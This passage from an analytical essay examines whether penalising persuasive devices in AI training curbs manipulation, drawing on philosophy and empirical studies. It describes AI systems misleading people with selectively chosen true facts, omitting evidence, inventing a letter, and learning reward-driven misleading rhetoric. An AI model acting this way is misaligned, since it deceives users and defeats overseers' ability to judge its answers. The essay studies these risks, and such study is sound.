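Leaving out evidence is not on the forbidden list either. In the theft trial, the defendants had hosted a sailor whose clothes ended up under a bed in one defendant's room. Mrs Ackerman, apparently the other defendant's wife, testified that she had carried the sailor's bag into the front room and put it on her own bed. A prosecutor trained with the penalty raised the stubborn juror's belief to 82% in two rounds without mentioning her testimony. The prosecutor trained without the penalty also left it out, so the penalty did not cause the omission, but it gave the model no reason to include the testimony.

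### How likely the selective falsehood is

The worked example assumes that an AI system can persuade people of a falsehood by choosing which true facts to present, much as GPT-4o did when it argued for conspiracy theories under instructions to be accurate. The evidence is mixed on whether training would push a system towards this method.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied two small Llama models before and after training to satisfy users, in a simulated shop where the AI knew more about the products than the customers did. The training increased the frequency of true but misleading statements by 57.8%, and of what the paper calls "empty rhetoric", flowery language that adds no substance, by 39.8%.

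Shoppers made worse choices when the assistant misled them with true statements, and the estimated harm from this rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale after training. Empty rhetoric had no meaningful effect on their choices before or after training. A penalty on flowery language would have made these assistants less annoying but would not have penalized the most harmful behaviour. The models are old and small and were rewarded for immediate satisfaction, so newer systems may behave better.

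*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) provides contrary evidence. It gave 12 language model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three true facts in favour of a decision and three against it. Each model wrote a neutral summary for the person making the decision, and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as persuading the person to invest.

The goal made the models put favourable facts earlier and describe facts in more flattering language, such as "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900. They rarely left a fact out. Even the model with the largest shift dropped, on balance, only about one additional unfavourable fact per eleven summaries. A perfect detector of devices would have caught most of the slant in these summaries, which counts in favour of the criterion.

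But these models had no reason to avoid framing, because nothing penalised it. They also had only six facts to report, so an omission would have been easy to notice. An AI system that answers a medical question chooses from thousands of facts and has to leave out nearly all of them. Giannouris and colleagues tested only how models respond to instructions. Someone would have to train models on scenarios like these, with and without a ban on devices, to find out whether the ban leads them to omit facts instead of framing them.

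### Whether duller explanations are a fair price

A defender of the penalty can accept that it makes honest answers duller and argue that the safety is worth it. An AI system talks to a great many people, and its manipulation may be hard to notice, so a few missing anecdotes seem a small loss. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, think precautions against manipulation are probably warranted even though nobody can yet define or measure it reliably.

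Kenton and colleagues defend a broad definition of manipulation, which covers any human response that benefits the AI system and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure. They acknowledge that it includes graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, sad stories, and jokes that depend on a brief false belief, and they call this breadth a notable downside. They accept it because, with a "safety/security mindset", they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it benefits people.

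That is a good argument for flagging devices but a weaker one for penalising them, because a flag leaves the answer unchanged until someone has looked at it, while a penalty changes what the system learns to write. Kenton and colleagues themselves want to know when manipulation occurs so that developers can reduce it "if appropriate".

If the penalty removed every device from the 1,000 answers and also stopped the manipulation in the 40 manipulative answers that used one, it would still make 570 honest answers duller. By this rough estimate, the penalty is worthwhile if a case of manipulation does more than about 14 times as much harm as a duller honest answer. Manipulation might well do that much harm when an AI system advises people on their savings.

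This assumes that the system becomes honest when it loses its devices. If half of the 40 manipulative answers turned into selective falsehoods, the harm would have to be more than 28 times as great for the penalty to be worthwhile, and if three-quarters did, more than 57 times. In the example of the four answers, no ratio of harms makes the penalty worthwhile, because it replaces a good, vivid, true explanation with a selective falsehood.

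Calling honest answers "duller" may also understate what they lose. In the same example, the overseer accepts the vivid truth 75% of the time and the plain truth 40% of the time. If patients respond as the overseer does, 35 more in every 100 go home without accepting that they are probably healthy after hearing the plain truth. The earlier evidence on natural frequencies suggests such a loss is possible, since far more people solved screening problems when given counts than when given probabilities. Carroll and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a developer treats all intentional influence as manipulation. An AI system that chooses the order of maths exercises would then be useless, because its whole purpose is to change what students believe about maths.

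Removing these devices could even make some falsehoods more believable. *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (Phillips, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people read more and less emotional versions of false headlines that made the same factual claim. People believed the emotional versions less. In a further experiment, emotional wording reduced belief in false claims more than in true ones, so it helped people tell them apart. A penalty on emotional language would teach an AI system to write its falsehoods in the calm style that readers trust more. These experiments used headlines, though, and a long conversation with a sympathetic chatbot might affect people differently.

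The defence is much stronger for a system that manipulates people often. If half of its answers were manipulative, and devices appeared in the same shares of honest and manipulative answers as before, a ban would affect 300 honest answers for every 400 manipulative ones. A developer who found such a system already in public use could reasonably ban stories and emotional appeals for a while, if someone also checked whether the system had started to mislead people with plain facts.

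## Attempts to repair the criterion

A developer who wants an AI system to keep telling stories like Maria's without manipulating anyone needs a narrower rule than a penalty on devices. Two of the earlier answers to the screening patient can test any such rule. Both are vivid, but the one with Maria's story and the theatre is true, and the one with the neighbour's death and the frightening warning is false. A good rule would penalise only the false answer, and a rater would have enough information to apply it.

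### A short list of dark tactics

The simplest repair replaces biases with a short list of tactics, such as inventing a deadline, making a threat, or making someone doubt their own memory. Honest speakers seldom need any of these. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are manipulative, and a listed tactic appears in 30% of those but only 1% of the honest ones. A detector that identified these tactics perfectly would flag 15 manipulative answers and about 10 honest ones. Honest answers would receive about 39% of the penalties, compared with 93% in the earlier example, where the penalty covered every story and frame. But the other 35 manipulative answers would go unpenalized.

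The tactics on such a list are wrong for different reasons. An invented deadline is wrong because it is false. If a sale does end on Friday, a shop assistant who mentions it is being helpful, and a rater can check the date. Whether it is wrong to make someone doubt their memory usually depends on the facts too. A pharmacist who tells a customer that he has already taken this morning's tablets makes him doubt his memory, and may save his life if she is right. People would call it gaslighting if she knew he remembered correctly.

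A threat can be wrong without containing anything false. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. He may mean every word, but the threat is wrong because he makes hurting himself the consequence of her refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes a milder case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a patient agrees to take a drug because the doctor has made clear that a refusal would upset him.

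To recognise pressure, a rater has to ask who controls the harmful consequence. A doctor who says stopping the tablets may cause a stroke is giving a warning, because she doesn't control whether the patient has one. If she says she will refuse to see the patient again if he stops taking them, she is making a threat. An AI companion that says it will be heartbroken if the user logs off is also applying pressure, whether or not it can be heartbroken.

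Some philosophers define manipulation as either of two kinds of wrong. In 1978, for example, Joel Rudinow defined it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that such definitions don't explain why both count as manipulation. That is a problem for a theory of manipulation, but a developer can penalise lies and threats without knowing what they have in common.

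The vivid truth contains no lie or threat, so it passes. The vivid falsehood contains a false claim about positive results, which a fact-checker could catch, but the neighbour's story would not affect the verdict. If the system only implied the claim, by telling the story and urging the patient to start treatment today, the short list might not cover it. The developer could add exaggerated fear to the list, as Google DeepMind did, but the rater would then have to know how dangerous a positive result is.

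*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) rejects all lists of inherently manipulative influences. Noggle's example is someone who describes starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail so that the listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. He does not think this is manipulation, although the same description could distract a listener from something he ought to be thinking about. Similarly, the encyclopedia entry allows that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative.

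### Hidden influence and the disclosure test

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) count influence as manipulation only if it is hidden, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. They think this explains why people feel "played" when they discover they have been manipulated.

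They apply the idea to nudges by asking whether a nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or tries to correct one. Nutrition labels pass this test. Putting healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, they think, though it may still be justified. The doctor's theatre should also pass, because it openly corrects the tendency to forget how rare a disease is. Maria's story is harder to classify, because the patient knows that she is hearing a story but probably doesn't know that the ease of remembering it will affect her estimate.

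Open guilt trips and nagging are the usual counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who guilt-trip someone openly have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed. That may be true of many guilt trips, but not of a teenager who asks for a new phone every evening at dinner. Klenk concludes in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt. Other philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggest that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, or at least deniable, but the teenager's intention is obvious too.

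A developer could test whether a persuasive technique depends on being hidden by disclosing it and checking whether it still works. Suppose a story moves people's estimates by 10 points, but by only 2 points when a note explains how such stories influence people. The drop suggests that the story worked mostly because people did not notice how it was influencing them.

Fluency exposes a weakness in this test. In the research Ye and colleagues reviewed, warning people that some statements might be false did not clearly change the effect of repetition. A party might therefore announce that it was repeating its slogan to make it feel true, and still benefit from the repetition. Susser and colleagues assume that people who know about an influence can take it into account when they decide. That is reasonable for a guilt trip, but people will find it hard to correct for an influence if they don't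 know how large it is.

Open nagging also passes the test, because the tactic is already in plain view. An honest appeal can fail it, as in the original experiment about Rokia, where people gave about half as much after learning how specific victims affect donors, although Rokia's need had not changed.

Announcing the speaker's reasons would be more revealing. The doctor could say that she is telling the patient about Maria because most people with this letter are healthy and percentages are hard to take in. Maria's story would probably still work. Someone telling the vivid falsehood would have to admit that the neighbour's story is there to frighten the patient, and that the answer leaves out the fifty healthy people in every fifty-one who get this letter, after which hardly anyone would still believe the conclusion.

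However, that announcement misleads mainly by leaving out a figure. A system that had the figure wrong would omit the correct figure, and so would one that had learned to hide it. Detecting the omission therefore requires someone else who knows what an honest announcement would contain.

Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of hidden influence is to people's autonomy. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so experiments are needed to find out whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. An experimenter would need to measure how the influence affected the person's thinking.

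### Harm to reasoning

El-Sayed and colleagues already include such harm in their third condition, which requires that an output be likely to subvert or degrade the user's decision-making. Without the wording about biases and misrepresentation, an output would be manipulative under their definition if it was likely to convince people and likely to make them decide less well. That rule covers the vivid falsehood but not the vivid truth. It also covers the selective falsehood, which misleads the patient with two true figures and no devices.

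The deleted words had some use. A doctor who honestly misreads a chart also leads the patient to decide less well, and few people would call that manipulation. Harm to reasoning also has to mean more than a bad result. El-Sayed and colleagues mention someone who follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The meal harms the child, but nobody has damaged the person's ability to reason.

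Noggle gives a more detailed account of what manipulation damages. He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting:

- beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant to their situation;
- desires should fit what the person thinks there is most reason to do;
- emotions should suit the situation, and draw attention to a fact only as far as it matters.

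On one account, manipulating someone means trying to move a psychological lever, such as an emotion, away from its ideal setting. In one of the account's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job. The reminder is true, and her anxiety about work may be reasonable. But her job has nothing to do with the visit, and Jack mentions it because she is easier to bully when she is anxious.

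Noggle defines the ideal settings by the speaker's own beliefs. This makes manipulation parallel to lying, since a person who sincerely says something false isn't lying. It also means that a doctor who believed the vivid falsehood would not be manipulating the patient, however badly she misled him. Noggle accepts the same result for a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears, but points out that we can condemn the racist on other grounds.

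On this view, one can rarely tell from the text alone whether one person manipulated another. To judge whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, one has to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thought Jones already was, and what effect Smith expected to have. Noggle concludes that a norm against manipulation works better through people's own guilt than through blame or punishment by others; training with a penalty is much closer to punishment than to guilt.

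Some philosophers, including Jason Hanna, measure the lapse against objective standards instead. An overseer would probably prefer this version, because the patient needs protection from sincere errors too. But Noggle warns that there is no procedure for deciding which facts are relevant to a situation, and that reasonable people often disagree about which emotion fits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, his 2025 book broadens the idea to describe manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. To apply this definition, a rater has to know what counts as a mistake.

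Gorin objects that Noggle's 1996 account overlooks manipulators who want their targets to do the right thing. In one of Gorin's cases, Dr Rasmussin has decided not to give an expensive treatment to Ms Jackson, who is ninety and has at most six months to live. She insists on having it, and he does not want to upset her by explaining, so he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" a treatment that he was never going to provide. Gorin thinks Dr Rasmussin has manipulated her, even though the doctor believes she has reached the right decision.

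In later work quoted in the encyclopedia entry, Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". One way to understand tracking is to ask what the speaker would have done if the reasons had been different. If a better test meant that only one in eleven people with the letter was healthy, a doctor whose influence tracks reasons would stop using Maria's story to reassure patients. Dr Rasmussin chose his wording because it would work on Ms Jackson. If some irrelevant fact would have discouraged her more easily, he might have used that instead.

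Massimo Renzo's account sets a stricter standard for the patient's own thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons. The target then either fails to do what there is reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Suppose the patient decides that she is probably healthy just because Maria comes to mind. Her conclusion is right but her reason is poor, and if the doctor intended this, it might count as manipulation on Renzo's account. The theatre would be less likely to count, because it shows her the numbers that make the conclusion true.

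In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann argues that a belief can be justified even if someone brought it about by exploiting a bias. He imagines Judith, who ignores good evidence because of her biases, and Arthur, who knows the truth and uses a different bias to lead her to it. Grundmann counts Arthur as part of the process that produced Judith's belief. If Arthur reliably steers her towards truths, the whole process is reliable, and she may have knowledge rather than a lucky true belief, even though the bias alone could easily have led her to something false.

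If Grundmann is right, a patient moved by Maria's story may know that she is probably healthy, provided the doctor would tell such stories only when they were representative. Her knowledge then depends on the doctor's reliability. An overseer training an AI system can't assume that the system is as reliable as Arthur, because its reliability is what the overseer is trying to find out.

It is also unclear which reasons count. Suppose the laboratory mixed up two samples, and the patient is ill. The facts give her a reason to start treatment, but the evidence she and her doctor have still supports telling her that she is probably healthy. According to the encyclopedia entry, which lists several such notions of a reason, accounts like Gorin's and Renzo's are hard to assess until their defenders choose one. For training, it seems fairest to judge an answer by the evidence available when the system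 gave it.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues for holding AI systems to stricter standards than people. He defines a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Applying this definition doesn't require guessing at the system's intentions, but it does require working out what a better-informed patient would choose. In the screening case, a rater can do this by looking up two error rates and how common the disease is. It is much harder when the system has more information about the subject than any of its raters.

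### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's account is about how the manipulator chooses a method. A manipulator wants a certain effect and does not care whether the method reveals reasons to the target. According to Klenk, a method reveals reasons if it makes someone more likely to act, think or feel as their reasons support, because they recognise those reasons. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this as well as arguments can. An influence avoids being manipulative only if it meets two conditions:

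1. the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the target;
2. the method does reveal reasons to the target.

This covers nagging and threats, because people who use them choose whatever will get results. It also covers Dr Rasmussin. A marketer whose poster lists a medicine's real benefits need not care about the welfare of everyone who passes it, as long as the poster's purpose is to show them those benefits. However, the second condition looks too strict. If it applied to each lesson, an honest teacher whose explanation confused the class would count as a manipulator, because she would not have revealed any reasons.

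Klenk first called this view carelessness. He now calls it the indifference view because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, while many manipulators plan carefully.

The view suits AI systems because it does not require an intention to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different notifications and keeps those that lead people to buy more. It could end up with tactics that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. The entry also mentions the possibility of blaming the designers for not taking enough care. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* likewise discusses recommender systems and generative AI as sources of influence that is neither accidental nor intended. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2025) proposes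 a research agenda on manipulation for designers of such systems.

The way developers trained a system is some evidence of indifference. If its reward depended only on whether people accepted its answers, then training favoured whatever made them accept, as it did for the prosecutors in the Old Bailey game. But such a system might still have learned to reveal reasons if raters liked that. Similarly, a shopkeeper can be honest because honesty is good for business, and we can only find out whether he cares about it for any other reason by seeing what he does when it stops being profitable.

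Klenk suggests that his conditions lend themselves to causal modelling, in which one asks how the choice of method would change if the circumstances did. With an AI system, an overseer can actually change the circumstances, for example by giving it the same patient with different facts. Let *t* be how often the system reassures patients when most people with the letter are healthy, and *f* how often it does so when most are ill. If *t* is 95% and *f* is 90%, the facts have little effect on whether the system reassures patients, but if *f* is 5%, they have a large effect.

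A second experiment would make the honest method less persuasive than an alternative. Suppose the theatre convinces 60% of patients, and a celebrity's unexplained endorsement of the same true conclusion convinces 70%. A system designed to help patients see why they were probably healthy would keep the theatre, and the overseer could raise the second figure until the system switched. Because both methods lead to the same true belief, this measures how much weight the system gives to patients understanding the reasons, separately from the weight it gives to the truth of what they believe.

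There is already some indirect evidence of this kind. When Costello and colleagues told several models to argue for conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, which an indifferent system would have had no reason to do. But a system might take more care in a test than in ordinary use. A system's own account of its motives is weaker evidence, as the Old Bailey prosecutor with the invented letter showed.

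Even good evidence of indifference would be about the system, not any particular answer. An indifferent system could give the vivid, true answer because raters liked it. On Klenk's account that answer would be manipulative, although the patient would be no worse off than if a conscientious doctor had said the same words. The account therefore seems better suited to deciding whether to release a system than which of its answers to penalise.

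### Manipulation without a sharp boundary

Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, so on his view we should expect exceptions to each of these rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he argues that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well this metaphor fits depends partly on whether the influencer gets "into the target's head" and on how far the influence departs from what people expect in that situation.

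Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, and thinks it only seems so because the extreme examples are bad. He counts small acts that put an insecure guest at ease as manipulation, and regards such influences as a "social lubricant" that people could hardly do without. Most people use the word more narrowly. But if Cohen is right, training a system never to manipulate anyone would make it less pleasant to talk to, and perhaps a worse teacher.

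In the earlier formula for the reward, *r* − *λm*, the mark *m* was either 0 or 1. If manipulation has no sharp boundary, *m* should take values in between. Suppose one rater gives Maria's story 0.2 and another gives it 0.4. With a binary mark and a threshold of 0.3, the first rater would give no penalty and the second would give the full penalty *λ*. With a graded mark, their penalties would differ by only 0.2*λ*. Grading reduces the effect of such disagreements on the reward, but the raters still need some reason to choose one number over another.

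Other philosophers would leave the definition unfinished. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that makes people complain about an influence and asking whether that feature is a problem. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. On her view, the overseer would ask what the patient was entitled to from the system. Plausibly, the patient was entitled to an explanation that left her able to judge her own situation.

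### Testing what the reader understood

The remaining repair is to allow every technique and test readers afterwards. An explanation is good if its readers can answer new questions about the subject, state the main objection to its conclusion, and hold that conclusion with appropriate confidence.

After hearing the vivid, true account, the patient could be asked what a positive result would mean if the disease affected one person in 20. In a theatre of a thousand people, 50 would be ill and about 48 of the 950 healthy people would get the letter, so someone with a letter would have about a 51% chance of being ill. A patient who understood the theatre example could work out that the chance is roughly half, while one who remembered only Maria would probably say that she was still very likely to be healthy. Her answer would therefore help separate what she learned from the theatre example from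 what she felt about the story, which counting the devices used could not do.

The main objection to the doctor's reassurance is that a 2% chance of illness is still far higher than the patient's original one in 1,000, so she needs a second test. If she can state this objection, she is less likely to throw the letter away. Someone who believed the vivid falsehood would have trouble explaining how a test that catches every case could be wrong about most of the people it flags.

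A scoring rule can measure whether her confidence is fitting. If she gives a probability *p* for an event whose real probability is *q*, and her penalty is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), then on average she loses

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Her average loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so she does best by being accurate. With a 2% chance of illness, a patient who says 2% loses 0.0196 on average, and one who believes the vivid falsehood and says 95% loses about 0.88. But a patient who says 0%, and so may see no point in a second test, loses only 0.0200, hardly more than the accurate one. A logarithmic penalty would suit medical advice better, because it grows without limit as someone approaches certainty in something false.

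In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in AI answers with how often the answers were right. People were overconfident when they read the models' ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. They became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanations were reworded to reflect how sure the model was. A rule that rewarded confidence that matched accuracy would have favoured the reworded explanations, whereas one that rewarded getting people to accept answers might have favoured the long ones.

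The timing of the test also matters. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with maths. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. An overseer who tested students only while they had the chatbot would have preferred the version with hints, but would also have concluded that the ordinary version was better than no chatbot.

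AI explanations can also do well on such tests. In a 2025 experiment by Greg Kestin and colleagues, 194 Harvard physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class. The instructors had already determined the correct answers and supplied the tutor with worked solutions.

Any test of understanding requires someone who knows the right answers. Otherwise, a reader who has absorbed a detailed conspiracy theory could pass by answering new questions consistently with the theory and reciting a weak version of the main objection. Testing understanding still has an advantage over the other repairs, because the overseer can choose the subjects. A developer could train a system to explain subjects where the answers are known, and hope that it explains other subjects in the same way. The system might instead learn to drill readers for the test, which would raise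 its scores without improving their understanding. Using questions the system hasn't seen would make that harder.

Testing people's understanding is also slow. A fair test may take days, while a rater can check a text for a story in seconds. Another AI model could stand in for the reader, but a model already trained on Bayes' rule might pass the test even when most patients couldn't follow the explanation. Sometimes people don't need to understand. A patient who asks how many tablets to take can sensibly trust the answer without being able to defend it.

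The largest gap in tests of understanding is that they don't detect pressure. The wife whose husband threatens to hurt himself understands her situation perfectly, and so do the parents whose teenager nags them. They could all answer any question about their situation, with appropriate confidence, and still give in. A developer who relied on these tests would need a separate rule against threats and nagging.

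In mathematics, people can sometimes avoid relying on persuasion. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so an AI system can explain the theorem with vivid anecdotes without affecting whether the proof is accepted. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. Few of the questions people bring to an AI system can be checked this way. In the patient's case, a computer can verify the step from the error rates to a 2% chance of illness, but someone has to test many healthy people to learn that the test gives a false alarm to 5% of them.
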